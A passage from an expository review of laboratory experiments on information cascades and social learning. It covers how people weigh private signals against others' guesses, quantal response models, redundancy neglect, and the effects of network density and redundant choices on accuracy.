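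The two groups did not face equally strong evidence, which could account for some of the gap. But a misleading count still lowered the chance of going against one's ball by about 35 percentage points in a statistical comparison that adjusted for this difference and included the symmetric sessions. Neither mistakes that cost little money nor always following one's own ball would produce that effect. Counting the guesses but giving one's own ball more than one vote might, although neither Anderson and Holt nor Alevy and colleagues set out to test such a rule.

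## Later experiments with choices made in sequence

Anderson and Holt's results did not show whether people count others' choices, trust their own signals too much or make careless mistakes. To find out, later experimenters used longer sequences of people, gave some participants better signals than others, and asked participants directly about their beliefs.

### A cascade problem in an exam

To rule out reasonable doubts about earlier people's choices, Huck and Oechssler put a cascade problem in the final exam of a microeconomics course that had covered Bayes' rule. Each of 63 students read about imaginary people who had chosen A or B in turn, all of them rationally. The prior probability that A was right was 49 percent. The Bayesian answer earned 4 points, worth about 5 percent of the grade. Each student answered one of three versions:

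| Earlier choices | Accuracy of earlier people's signals | Student's own signal | Choice by Bayes' rule | Choice by counting | Students making the Bayesian choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | A, 90% accurate | B | Tie | 6 of 21 |
| A, A | 60% | B, 65% accurate | A | A | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B | 60% | A, 65% accurate | A | B | 16 of 21 |

In the version with four B's, the second imaginary person and everyone after her would have chosen B whichever signal they received. The four choices therefore reveal only the first person's signal, which is weaker than the student's own.

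Bayes' rule fitted 29 of the 63 answers, or 46 percent (the article's text gives 53 percent, but the counts in its table work out to 46). The rule "follow your own signal" fitted 45, or 71 percent. Counting did worst, since only 12 of the 42 students given the two versions where it has a definite answer chose that answer.

The students also had to explain their answers. Nobody gave the correct reasoning for the two versions in which Bayes' rule goes against the student's own signal, and only three did for the version with four B's. About 40 percent considered only their own signal or gave it too much weight. Most of the 16 correct answers in the last row were therefore probably accidental.

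Low stakes do not explain these mistakes well. In the version with a single B, the two options were almost equally probable, but a student who answered wrong still lost all 4 points. However, each student answered only once and had no chance to learn from experience.

### How much contrary evidence people need

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled data from 13 experiments to measure how far people trust their own signals. For each combination of earlier guesses and private signal, he estimated from the data how often going against the signal would have been right. Because these estimates reflect the mistakes earlier participants actually made, sensible doubts about their guesses are not counted as errors.

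A person who judged the evidence correctly would abandon her signal as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants did not do it. In the 2008 working paper, Weizsäcker calculated that participants earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs in these situations, slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

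Part of this effect came from the method. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that the estimates depended on which urns and balls happened to be drawn. Participants knew the true probabilities, but in a small experiment the actual draws could differ a good deal from them. In four of the treatments, the estimates even implied that the first person in line, who had only her own signal, should bet against it.

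To see how much this mattered, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who understood the evidence correctly but made random errors. These players also seemed to trust their own signals too much when measured in Weizsäcker's way. They appeared to need odds of about 1.3 to 1 or 1.9 to 1 before abandoning a signal, depending on their error rate.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true probabilities, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95 percent of their data overlapped with Weizsäcker's. The bias remained, but it was smaller:

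| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one's signal is wrong at which half of people abandon it | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Share who follow others when they should | 44% | 60% |

When participants should have followed their own signal, 92 percent did. The bias reduced earnings only modestly. Participants earned 87 percent of what the best choices would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signal.

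The difference between the two estimates matters in the most common test of a cascade. Suppose Ann and Bob both guess A in the symmetric task and Carol draws a *b*. If their guesses reveal two *a* balls, her own ball points to the wrong urn with probability 0.67. Weizsäcker's estimate implies that the average person in her place would narrowly stick with her own ball, while the corrected estimate implies that she would follow the others.

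Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) raised a further objection in *Information Choice in a Social Learning Experiment*. For everyone after the first few people in line, following others is usually the better choice, so most possible mistakes involve relying too much on one's own signal. A careless person would therefore appear to distrust the crowd.

Each person in a group of four had to choose between drawing a ball and seeing the earlier guesses. With the symmetric urns, a ball indicates the right urn 67 percent of the time. Seeing two independent guesses is no better for the third person. Both guesses are right with probability 4/9, and they disagree with probability 4/9, in which case she has to toss a coin, so she is right 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 of the time. If the earlier people sometimes make mistakes, she should prefer a ball. The fourth person can follow the majority of three guesses,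 which is right 74 percent of the time if all three are independent and free of mistakes.

In the experiment, most people who were third in the sequence already chose to see the guesses. Most people who were fourth did too, although by then the guesses were less reliable than a ball, because some earlier people had copied and others had guessed against the information they had chosen. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the bias towards private signals may come from the standard design. However, their experiment tests which information people seek, not how they combine a signal with guesses they have already seen.

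### When a signal contradicts an earlier belief

De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, measured how people combine another person's prediction with their own private signal. Participants took turns predicting the value of a good. The second person in each sequence stated a belief about the value after seeing the first person's prediction, and again after receiving a private signal.

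In the two-urn task, suppose Ann's announcement leads Bob to put the odds on urn A at 2 to 1. An *a* ball should then raise his odds to 4 to 1, and a *b* ball should lower them to 1 to 1. Any doubts Bob has about Ann should already be included in the 2 to 1 odds, so they give him no reason to treat one ball as stronger evidence than the other.

De Filippis and colleagues found that people updated as Bayes' rule requires when a signal confirmed their first belief, but gave the signal too much weight when it contradicted that belief. In the example, Bob would correctly reach odds of 4 to 1 after drawing an *a*, but would think urn B more likely after drawing a *b*.

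They explain this with a model called *Likelihood Ratio Test Updating*. A person in this model has more than one view of how reliable her predecessor is, and may change her view when new evidence makes it seem implausible. Bob has no reason to question Ann's judgement if he draws an *a*, but if he draws a *b*, he concludes that she probably made a mistake and discards evidence he had just accepted.

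Experiments that record only guesses can detect overweighting of a signal only when the signal and the crowd disagree, which is where De Filippis and colleagues found it. So the pooled results may not show that people overvalue their own evidence in general.

### Broken cascades and quantal response

Under Bayes' rule, a cascade continues until new public information arrives. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, tested this with sequences long enough to show whether cascades last. Students at Caltech and UCLA produced 322 sequences of 20 or 40 guesses, with signals that were right either 5/9 or 6/9 of the time. The paper defines a cascade as beginning when one urn leads by two guesses. Every sequence contained at least one cascade, but in 297 of them, or 92 percent, somebody broke a cascade.

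Sequences of 40 guesses with the weaker signals had 7.5 cascades on average, each lasting about two guesses. With the stronger signals, there were 3.7 cascades, each lasting about eight guesses. Anderson and Holt's sequences of six were too short to show this pattern.

Of the people who broke cascades, 84 percent had drawn a ball that contradicted the cascade, so a break was evidence for the other urn. After a break, fewer than 6 percent of correct cascades gave way to a wrong one, while more than 21 percent of wrong cascades gave way to a correct one. Later cascades were more often right than earlier ones.

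Goeree and colleagues explain these results with *quantal response equilibrium*. In this model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and costlier mistakes are rarer. Everyone also knows how often the others make mistakes and allows for it. If a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0, the standard version is:

probability of guessing A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>λ(1 − 2π)</sup>)

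Here π is the probability of urn A given everything the person knows, and λ measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. If λ is 0, they choose either urn with equal probability. As λ grows, their choices approach those of a perfect Bayesian. Goeree and colleagues estimated a λ of 6.12 from their data. At that value, a person chooses the less likely urn 34 percent of the time when the more likely one has a probability of 5/9, 12 percent of the time at 2/3, and 2.5 percent at 4/5.

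Quantal response is an alternative to counting as an explanation because it also makes longer runs more persuasive. If everyone were a perfect Bayesian, the guesses inside a cascade would carry no information. But if people make mistakes, someone whose ball contradicts the cascade is more likely to break it than someone whose ball matches it, so each guess that continues the cascade is weak evidence that it is correct.

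The table below shows the size of this effect for the symmetric urns at the estimated λ. Everyone in the line has an ordinary ball. The last column shows what an onlooker would do with an 80 percent accurate private signal for urn B.

| Earlier guesses, all A | Probability of A for someone with a *b* ball | Chance that she guesses A | Chance that the onlooker guesses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 60% | 16% |
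| 4 | 0.60 | 77% | 29% |
| 6 | 0.63 | 84% | 39% |
| 8 | 0.66 | 87% | 47% |

Experimenters cannot conclude that people count just because people with ordinary signals follow long runs more readily than short ones, since quantal response also predicts this. But unlike counting, quantal response predicts that the better option is always the more popular one, as long as people know how often others make mistakes. If most people choose the worse option, they must therefore be misjudging the evidence.

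Quantal response alone implies that people choose each urn half the time when the evidence is evenly balanced, but 85 percent followed their own ball. Goeree and colleagues therefore added a second parameter for the weight that people give their own signal, which improved the fit considerably. The best estimate was 2.46, meaning that people treated their own ball as if it were about two and a half balls. A person who weighs her ball this way needs more than two clear guesses against it before she gives it up.

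### Limited depth of reasoning

People may also make mistakes because they think too little about how others reason. Goeree and colleagues tested a *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which some people choose at random, others assume that everyone else chooses at random, and more sophisticated people expect a mixture of the less sophisticated types. Alone, this model fitted about as well as basic quantal response. It fitted best when combined with quantal response and extra weight on one's own signal, so the data do not point to a single cause.

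In *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory* (2004), Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker tested how deeply people reason. Participants saw the earlier guesses for free but had to pay a small fee for a private signal. Duffy and colleagues explain that only the first person should have bought one.

If Ann bought a signal and guessed A, Bob, who chooses second, can copy her and be right 2/3 of the time. If he buys a signal that agrees with hers, his chance of being right rises to 4/5, but if it disagrees, his chance falls to 1/2. The probability of agreement is 5/9, so his average chance with a signal is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as if he had copied Ann without buying one. Carol should realise that Bob only copied Ann, and copy them both without buying a signal.

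In practice, people bought far more signals than this. Grosse and Kirchkamp (2009), in *Learning from the Experiments of Others*, write that Kübler and Weizsäcker attribute this to participants reasoning only a few steps ahead and misjudging how often earlier people made mistakes.

Short chains of reasoning can lead people either to distrust others too much or to mistake copied choices for new evidence.

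### Chicago traders and students

The traders studied by Alevy and colleagues illustrate that trusting one's own signal is sensible if other people really do make mistakes. The 55 market professionals followed Bayes' rule in 75 percent of their decisions, and the 54 students did so in 81 percent. When Bayes' rule required a person to go against her own ball, 49 percent of the traders and 61 percent of the students did. Yet the two groups guessed the urn correctly about equally often.

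The traders' first two guesses in each line contained more mistakes than the students', so they were weaker evidence. Alevy and colleagues used a quantal response model to estimate how much weaker. With the symmetric urns, a third person who had heard two guesses of A and drawn a *b* would put the probability of urn A at 0.67 if nobody made mistakes. Given the actual mistakes, the probability was 0.59 among students and 0.51 among traders, so a trader in that position gained almost nothing by following the others.

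With the asymmetric urns, 12 percent of the traders' cascade choices were wrong, compared with 25 percent of the students'. Traders, but not students, were more willing to join a cascade when the people ahead of them had followed Bayes' rule earlier in the session. This suggests that the traders judged the quality of the guesses as well as their number. But they did no better than the students when the count was misleading.

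The traders also improved with practice. Between the first three rounds and the last three, the rate at which they joined wrong cascades fell from 13 to 2 percent, and the rate at which they joined correct ones rose from 24 to 46 percent. The students showed no significant change.

### Well-informed people who follow the crowd

The clearest evidence for counting comes from experiments in which some people have better signals than the crowd. As in the example of twelve people who all choose A, a Bayesian with a strong enough signal ignores a cascade of any length, while someone who counts guesses eventually follows the crowd.

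In *Fragility of Information Cascades*, Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) report an experiment with 96 students in Strasbourg. In each round, nine people with signals that were 2/3 accurate guessed in turn which urn had been chosen. Seven others, with stronger signals that were 4/5 accurate, watched these guesses and made their own. Urn A had a 55 percent chance of being chosen. A strong signal carried as much evidence as two ordinary ones, so anyone who had one should always have followed it.

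The well-informed people broke just under 35 percent of the cascades they faced. In a second experiment, participants earned money for reporting accurate probabilities, and their confidence kept rising as the run of identical guesses grew longer.

Koessler and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make errors and may misjudge the errors of others. Errors alone are unlikely to explain it fully. In the table above, the onlooker with an 80 percent accurate signal follows the crowd less than half the time even after eight identical guesses. The comparison is rough because the prior in Strasbourg slightly favoured one urn and people there may have made mistakes at a different rate.

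March and Ziegelmeyer's *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018) examined the same behaviour in more detail. Seven people whose signals were 67 percent accurate guessed publicly in turn. Eight others saw these guesses and then guessed privately, using signals that were 57, 67 or 86 percent accurate. One state had a prior probability of 55 percent.

March and Ziegelmeyer estimated from the data that a run of public guesses never reflected more than two private signals. Together with the prior, two such signals give odds of at most 4.9 to 1 in favor of the run's guess. An 86 percent accurate signal that contradicts the run gives odds of 6 to 1 against that guess, so a person who had one should always have followed their own signal.

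But the average person with a strong signal followed the majority when the public guesses against her signal outnumbered those for it by four or more. These people lost so much that they would have been better off seeing no guesses at all. Quantal response with correct beliefs cannot explain this result, since most people chose the worse option.

Someone who treated every guess as an independent signal would multiply the odds by 2 each time. It would take three guesses to outweigh a strong signal, because 2 × 2 = 4 is less than 6 and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 is more. The average participant gave in after four guesses, whereas a Bayesian would never have given in.

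People with weak signals made the opposite mistake. When a single public guess contradicted their 57 percent accurate signal, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the signal, although the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong. People with 67 percent accurate signals did fairly well.

### Why the well-informed give in

In three further experiments, March and Ziegelmeyer changed what people saw before they guessed. They classed participants as conformists if they tended to follow others too much and as dissenters if they relied too much on their own signals:

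| What participants saw | Conformists | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Other players' signals | 14% | 32% |
| Guesses by computer players that used Bayes' rule | 44% | 16% |
| Guesses by other people | 34% | 49% |

When participants saw others' signals instead of their choices, they only needed to combine the evidence. Those with strong signals still abandoned them too readily. On average, they went against their signal when the incentive to follow it was 1.4 times as strong as the incentive to abandon it. Simply counting signals would have a similar effect. Ignoring the prior, a strong signal against two contrary signals of ordinary quality leaves odds of about 1.5 to 1 in its favour, but a count would be two to one against it.

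Replacing the signals with computer guesses tripled the share of conformists. Participants knew the computers used Bayes' rule, so they had no reason to suspect mistakes. Yet many apparently treated each guess in a run as evidence of a matching signal, much as in Eyster and Rabin's naive inference.

When the guesses came from people, the share of dissenters tripled. March and Ziegelmeyer conclude that participants underestimated how much attention the others paid to their own signals. This belief accounts for most of the excessive trust in weak and ordinary signals. It also partly protected people with strong signals from following the crowd.

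An earlier experiment, reported in *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer, 2012), found both biases in the same data. Participants lost far more by following the crowd naively than by trusting their own signals too much.

Other work also suggests that people trust majorities too readily. In an experiment by Christoph Brunner and Jacob Goeree, which March and Ziegelmeyer summarise, participants knew only how many others had chosen each option, and some were better informed than others. According to Callander and Hörner's theory, following the minority can be the better choice in this setting, as in the example of the lone diner in restaurant B. Participants tended to follow the majority anyway, but they lost little by it, because it was close to the best they could do given how the others actually behaved.

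### Learning from choices and payoffs

A *two-armed bandit* is a choice between two options, such as slot machines, that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. A person learns how good an option is only by trying it. If she has tried neither, her choice is a guess, and an observer can't learn from it which option is better.

Asanov (2021), in *Bandit cascade*, had people choose in sequence between two such options. They could see their predecessors' choices and the outcomes of their own choices. Participants followed choices that contained no information, formed cascades on them, and lost money as a result.

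Someone who counts choices regardless of their source would do this. But Asanov found that neither Eyster and Rabin's model of naive herding nor full Bayesian reasoning fit the results. Even a naive person in their model would learn nothing from someone she knew had no private evidence. Participants may have responded to the choices themselves or wanted to conform.

People also sought out uninformative choices in a 2015 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv. According to Duffy and colleagues, participants could either receive an informative private signal or see the choices of people who had not received one. They picked the second option about a third of the time.

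In Grosse and Kirchkamp's experiment, 94 students chose between two options over three rounds. One option paid 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. Some students worked in pairs and saw each other's choices and results, while others made both choices themselves. "Counting" here instead means choosing the option with more successes so far, ignoring failures.

This rule wastes information. If both members of a pair try the first option and fail, the odds are 9 to 1 that the second option is better. A Bayesian would switch, but a counter would see no successes for either option and choose at random. Grosse and Kirchkamp calculate that perfect players would average 1.80 successes each, while two counters paired together would average 1.72 each.

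The students averaged 1.75 successes in pairs and 1.71 when they made both choices themselves. After the first round, pairs made at least one mistake in 10 percent of rounds, and single players did in 15 percent. The count rule could account for 31 percent of the pairs' mistakes and 26 percent of the single players'.

Even these shares may be too high. The count rule and the best strategy led to opposite choices in only about 2 percent of rounds. In most of the other cases where the two differed, one of them allowed either option, so a mistake consistent with counting could easily have had another cause. The experiment shows that people can do well when they see results as well as choices, but it provides little evidence about whether they count other people's choices.

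### Do people respond to the number of choices?

People may respond more to the number of earlier choices than to the information behind them, which would reconcile these findings. They would then underweight short runs, which contain nearly all the information, and overweight long runs, which add hardly any.

Oberhammer and Stiehler (2001), in *Does Cascade Behavior in Information Cascades Reflect Bayesian Updating?*, provide evidence for this pattern. Their 48 participants had signals that were 60 percent accurate. By Bayes' rule, someone whose signal contradicts a cascade should follow the cascade with the same confidence at every place in the line. Yet people became more willing to follow as the line grew:

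| Place in line | Share following a cascade against their own signal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 6 | 88% |

Koessler and colleagues found much the same among people with ordinary signals. About two-thirds followed after two identical guesses, and almost all did after more than four. Quantal response also produces this kind of rise, so the stronger evidence is that well-informed people followed long runs when they should not have, both in Strasbourg and in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment. Asanov's results also fit, because his participants followed choices that contained no information.

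The pooled analyses fit the first half of the explanation, since people often stayed with their own signal when the evidence against it was only moderately strong. They do not test the second half, because most participants had signals similar to everyone else's. Following a long run was therefore usually the right choice, and giving it too much weight would not have shown up as a mistake.

Several results do not fit the counting rule. In Huck and Oechssler's exam, 16 of 21 students followed their own signal over four identical choices that contradicted it. The exam's imaginary people may be less persuasive than real ones, but someone who counts choices should treat both the same way. Duffy and colleagues found that people turned to others' guesses too early, when they could see only two. In their long sequences, Goeree and colleagues saw people repeatedly break cascades, and could describe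 the data well without assuming that anyone gave too much weight to others' guesses.

Oberhammer and Stiehler also tested directly whether confidence grew. Participants named the highest price they would pay to take part in a round in which a correct guess was worth 100 units. The computer drew a random price, and they paid that price to take part if it was no higher than their limit. They could not gain by misstating their limit, so a higher limit should reflect greater confidence.

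The limits of the 15 people whose guesses always agreed with the standard model varied, whereas Bayes' rule implies constant limits. When their own signal contradicted the cascade, their average limit rose from 48 units at the third place to 61 at the fourth, then was about 59 at later places. If they had added up the guesses as independent evidence, it would have kept rising. They seem to have given extra weight to the third identical guess but little or none to those after it.

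The findings of De Filippis and colleagues suggest a different reason why people give short runs little weight. Their participants saw only one earlier prediction, yet they used their own signal correctly when it agreed with that prediction. A general tendency to undervalue small numbers of choices would apply whether or not the signal agreed. People may instead doubt a predecessor who seems to be wrong. A longer run may overcome this doubt because several people are less likely to have made the same mistake.

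Differences between people complicate any single explanation. March and Ziegelmeyer found that the participants who guessed privately in their main experiment split almost equally into successful learners, conformists and dissenters. Participants could therefore underweight short runs and overweight long ones on average because dissenters resist the first few guesses and conformists follow the rest. But a mixture of types probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because both mistakes, trusting weak signals too much and abandoning strong ones too easily, were common among the participants.

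## Experiments on overlapping information: do people count the same evidence twice?

Well-informed participants who followed a long run of guesses may have mistaken copied guesses for new evidence, an error called redundancy neglect. They may also have misjudged how often other people make mistakes, or disliked disagreeing with a crowd. To measure redundancy neglect on its own, experimenters let participants answer with numbers, from which they could infer how much weight participants gave each piece of evidence. Some experimenters also replaced the earlier participants with computers that followed known rules.

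### Reports with a known shared source

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people in Bonn to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, made independent estimates that were equally reliable and right on average. Every participant saw A's estimate and three reports from "intermediaries". In one group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of B, C and D unchanged. In the other, each intermediary averaged one of those estimates with A's. The instructions explained this, and participants had to work out sample reports correctly before starting.

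In one task, the container held 10 items and the computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0:

| What the participant saw | Independent reports | Overlapping reports |
|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 12 | 12 |
| Intermediary 1 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Intermediary 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Intermediary 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Average of the four numbers | 7.75 | 9.88 |

Both groups had the same information, because someone with overlapping reports could recover each original estimate by doubling the intermediary's number and subtracting A's. For intermediary 1, this gives 21 − 12 = 9. The best answer for both groups was therefore 7.75. A participant who averaged the overlapping numbers would say 9.88, giving A's estimate five times the weight of any other.

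To compare tasks, Enke and Zimmermann put every answer on a common scale:

neglect = (answer − correct answer) / (answer with full neglect − correct answer)

A score of 0 means that the participant fully corrected for the overlap, and a score of 1 means that she ignored it. In this task, the median answer with overlapping reports was 9.2, a score of 0.68. Each participant completed ten tasks, and her median score served as the measure of her neglect. The table shows the score of the typical (median) participant in several versions of the experiment:

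| Version | Overlapping reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Triple stakes | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Fewer computers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 | – |
| Advice to work out the computers' own estimates | 0.00 | – |

People averaged independent reports almost perfectly, but when the reports overlapped, the typical participant's estimate was about two-thirds of the way from the correct estimate to the one that ignores the overlap entirely. This error reduced their earnings in the standard version to an average of €10.25, including a fixed fee, compared with €12.92 for people with independent reports.

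Raising the maximum prize from €10 to €30 made almost no difference. If participants had understood the problem but not bothered to correct for it, tripling the prize should have made them try harder. They seem to have had the necessary skills but not noticed the problem. A hint that told them only to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what that implied for their reports removed most of the neglect. Using fewer computers eliminated the neglect for the typical participant, even though participants still had to recover each estimate in the same way.

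### Did people take every number at face value?

To test whether participants were averaging whatever appeared on the screen without thinking about where it came from, Enke and Zimmermann distorted the numbers in simpler ways. When the intermediaries multiplied independent estimates by 1.5, nearly everyone undid the multiplication.

In another version, a machine added a known constant to each overlapping report. In the task above, the constant was −6, so participants saw 12, 4.5, 5 and 0, which average 5.38. The median answer was 9, close to the 9.88 that results from removing the constant and then averaging all four numbers. People had corrected for the constant but not for the overlap.

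Scores also differed greatly between people, clustering near 0 and near 1. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of participant, 17 percent fell into a group that was almost exactly right. The other 83 percent fell into a group with an average score of 0.79, and answers within that group varied widely.

The size of the effect depends on the setting. In a version where people were told how the true values were distributed and all four estimates passed through intermediaries, the typical score was 0.39. In their 2013 working paper, Enke and Zimmermann also found that people neglected the overlap between forecasts in two newspaper articles when predicting German economic growth.

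### One at a time and four at a time

Correcting for overlap is harder when the reports come from people rather than computers, because people may not follow their instructions. Eyster and colleagues studied this with the adding task described earlier, in which each participant tries to report the sum of her own number and everyone's numbers from earlier rounds. Half of the 168 participants, who were students at University College London, moved one at a time, and the other half moved in groups of four.

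When people move one at a time, each entry should be the running total, so the next person only has to add her own number to the latest entry. From the third turn onwards, 75 percent of entries followed this rule, and about 5 percent came from adding up all the earlier entries. Participants earned £18.25 on average, more than the £16.99 they would have earned by entering only their own numbers.

They could have succeeded without understanding why the earlier entries were redundant, since a person can follow the rule just by treating the last entry as the latest total.

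With four people moving at once, no single entry contains everything. In one game, the first four numbers were −8, −10, −6 and 6, which add up to −18. The second four were −2, −6, 16 and 0. Each second-round participant should have added her own number to −18, which gives −20, −24, −2 and −18. These entries add up to −64, but that total includes the first-round sum of −18 four times. A third-round participant therefore has to subtract it three times:

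−64 − 3 × (−18) = −10

This is the correct sum of all eight numbers. The subtraction is the anti-imitation that Eyster and Rabin's theory requires.

In the actual game, two of the second-round entries were wrong, and two third-round participants added up everything they saw, entering −98 and −96 when the right answers were −18 and −16. By the sixth round, the earlier numbers added up to only −12, but three of the four entries were below −1,600.

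The most extreme entry, −2,046, came from someone who had applied the theoretically correct rule without error. By the sixth round, that rule multiplies the first-round entries by 81 and the second-round entries by −27, which magnifies any mistakes in them.

Across all 21 games with four people at a time, the entries matched the two rules this often:

| Round | Correct rule | Adding up everything |
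|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 26% |
| 5 | 7% | 35% |
| 6 | 2% | 10% |

The third round is the fairest test, because 80 percent of second-round entries were correct and the rule still gave roughly the right answer. In later rounds, a sensible participant might have abandoned the rule because she doubted the earlier entries. Participants also improved at the third round with practice, even though they were not told the right answers between games. The number who subtracted correctly in that round rose from 1 of 28 in the first of their three games to 16 of 28 in the last.

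In the third round, participants gave the first-round numbers a weight of about 3 on average. The correct weight is 1, and adding up everything gives a weight of 5, so the typical error was about half of what it would be if participants ignored the overlap completely. By the sixth round, the weight had grown to nearly 20.

Participants who moved four at a time earned £14.93 on average, but would have earned £18.32 by entering only their own numbers. In the last three rounds, they earned £8.90 instead of £16.60. A minority of careful participants could not prevent these losses, because later participants added the careful participants' entries to many others.

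### Redundancy neglect or overconfidence?

People may also give the wrong weight to others' information because they overrate their own. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have equally good signals and announce exact probabilities in turn. If Carol completely ignores the overlap between Ann's and Bob's announcements, she gives Ann's signal a weight of 2 and Bob's and her own a weight of 1 each. If she allows for the overlap but thinks the others' signals are only half as informative as hers, the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The first error gives too much influence to early signals, and the second to each person's own signal.

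Marco Angrisani and co-authors compared overconfidence and redundancy neglect as explanations in a 2021 experiment in which people took turns stating their beliefs about the value of a good. Overconfidence fitted the results better. This is less surprising given how well people did in the adding task when they moved one at a time and needed only the latest entry.

### When seeing more people lowers accuracy

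Outside the laboratory, people usually see only some of the choices made before theirs. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested whether people guess more accurately when they see more of the earlier guesses. They recruited 1,040 people online and arranged them in sequences of 40. Each person had a 25 percent chance of seeing any given earlier guess on *sparse* networks and a 75 percent chance on *dense* ones. Each person also had a private signal, and a guess based on that signal alone would be right 69 percent of the time.

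Someone who reasons correctly should do well on both dense and sparse networks. Dasaratha and He calculated that if everyone were Bayesian, the fortieth person on a dense network would be right at least 97 percent of the time, so a sparse network could improve accuracy by at most three percentage points.

Naive inference leads to a different prediction, because early guesses reach later people by more routes in a dense network. The first person's guess can reach the tenth person directly or through the people in between. On average, about 1.5 such routes connect them on a sparse network and about 66 on a dense one. If people announced exact probabilities and added up everything they heard, the tenth person would count the first person's signal once for every route.

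When people make yes-or-no guesses, more new evidence enters the sequence on a sparse network than on a dense one. The fourth person has a 42 percent chance of seeing none of the earlier guesses on a sparse network, compared with under 2 percent on a dense network. When she sees none, her guess reflects only her own signal. A naive group on a dense network therefore tends to quickly settle on whatever the first few people guessed.

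Dasaratha and He also calculated exactly how accurate naive people would be. The table compares their prediction with what happened:

| | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction, person 40 | 88% | 78% |
| Actual accuracy, persons 33 to 40 | 78% | 73% |
| Actual accuracy, persons 10 to 20 | 72% | 73% |

Among the last eight people in each sequence, seeing others' guesses raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on sparse networks and 4.1 points on dense ones, compared with using their own signals alone. A gap this large between the two network types would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. Over all 40 people, accuracy did not differ significantly between sparse and dense networks, because dense networks helped slightly at first.

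People were about equally willing to follow others on sparse and dense networks. The last eight participants in each sequence went against their own signal 138 times on sparse networks and 136 times on dense ones. But they were right in 82 percent of those cases on sparse networks and only 71 percent on dense ones, so the guesses they followed were better on sparse networks.

Seeing many guesses might also just confuse people. To check this, Dasaratha and He ran a second experiment in which the first 32 people saw only their own signals, so those who came later saw guesses that were independent of one another. Seeing more of these independent guesses raised the later people's accuracy from 68.2 percent, when they had a 25 percent chance of seeing each guess, to 72.5 percent, when they had a 75 percent chance.

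Participants seem to have neglected some redundancy but also relied on their private signals, as in earlier sequence experiments, so the results do not show that everyone was naive. Across the whole first experiment, people went against their own signals only 37 percent as often as the naive model predicts. Their late guesses on sparse networks were also 10 percentage points less accurate than the model predicts.

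### When redundant choices improve accuracy

In a direct test, *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) found that people were better off seeing choices based on information they already had, contrary to what the evidence above suggests.

Participants had to guess whether an urn held six red balls and four green, or four red and six green. In each of 20 rounds, everyone made a guess, drew a ball and put it back. Of the 606 participants, 82 played in groups of eight in which everyone saw all the balls drawn so far. Another 152 played in the same way but also saw one another's past guesses. A table on the screen recorded everything, so nobody had to rely on memory.

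The best strategy in both versions is to count the balls and choose the colour that has come up more often. The guesses add no information, because everyone who made them saw the same balls. Treating the guesses as new evidence could only make people's choices worse.

Yet those who saw the guesses identified the urn correctly about 5 percentage points more often. They also agreed more, with majorities about 10 points larger. When the colours were close in number, 79 percent of them chose the colour that was ahead, compared with 73 percent of those who saw only the balls. People relied heavily on others' guesses when the count was close and hardly at all when one colour was far ahead.

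The evidence in close cases was often stronger than it looked, although Agranov and colleagues call it weak. They counted any lead of up to 14 balls as close. Each extra ball multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a lead of 14 gives odds of about 292 to 1. Someone looking at 83 red balls and 69 green should be almost certain of the red urn, but she can easily misjudge such a tally at a glance.

The overall advantage of 5 points has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the statistical evidence for it is modest. Everyone who saw only the balls took part online, while half of the sessions with visible guesses were held in a laboratory. This difference in setting probably does not explain the advantage, since people who saw the guesses behaved much the same online and in the laboratory.

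### Why copying helps someone who miscounts

The guesses contained information about the count, though nothing new about the urn. Two people who look at the same 152 balls may make different mistakes, and one person's guess can then correct the other's.

Suppose three people each have a 73 percent chance of reading a close tally correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 82 percent of the time. A fourth person who is no better at counting would therefore do better to follow the majority, even though all four are looking at the same balls.

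Agranov and colleagues describe this behaviour with a simple model. Each person responds to a weighted sum of the balls and one other person's guess:

probability of guessing red = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(βS + γA)</sup>)

S = (red balls − green balls) / (total number of balls)<sup>ψ</sup>

*A* is the last guess of a randomly chosen group member, coded as 1 for red and −1 for green. The weights β and γ measure how strongly people respond to the balls and to the guess. The exponent ψ determines how much less people respond to a given difference between the red and green counts as the total number of balls grows. It would be 0 under Bayes' rule, because only the difference matters, and 1 if people looked only at the proportion of red balls.

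For people who saw only balls, the estimates were 1.02 for β and 0.57 for ψ. With these values, a person guesses red 65 percent of the time after seeing five red balls and three green ones, but 53 percent of the time after seeing 77 red and 75 green, although the two samples are equally strong evidence.

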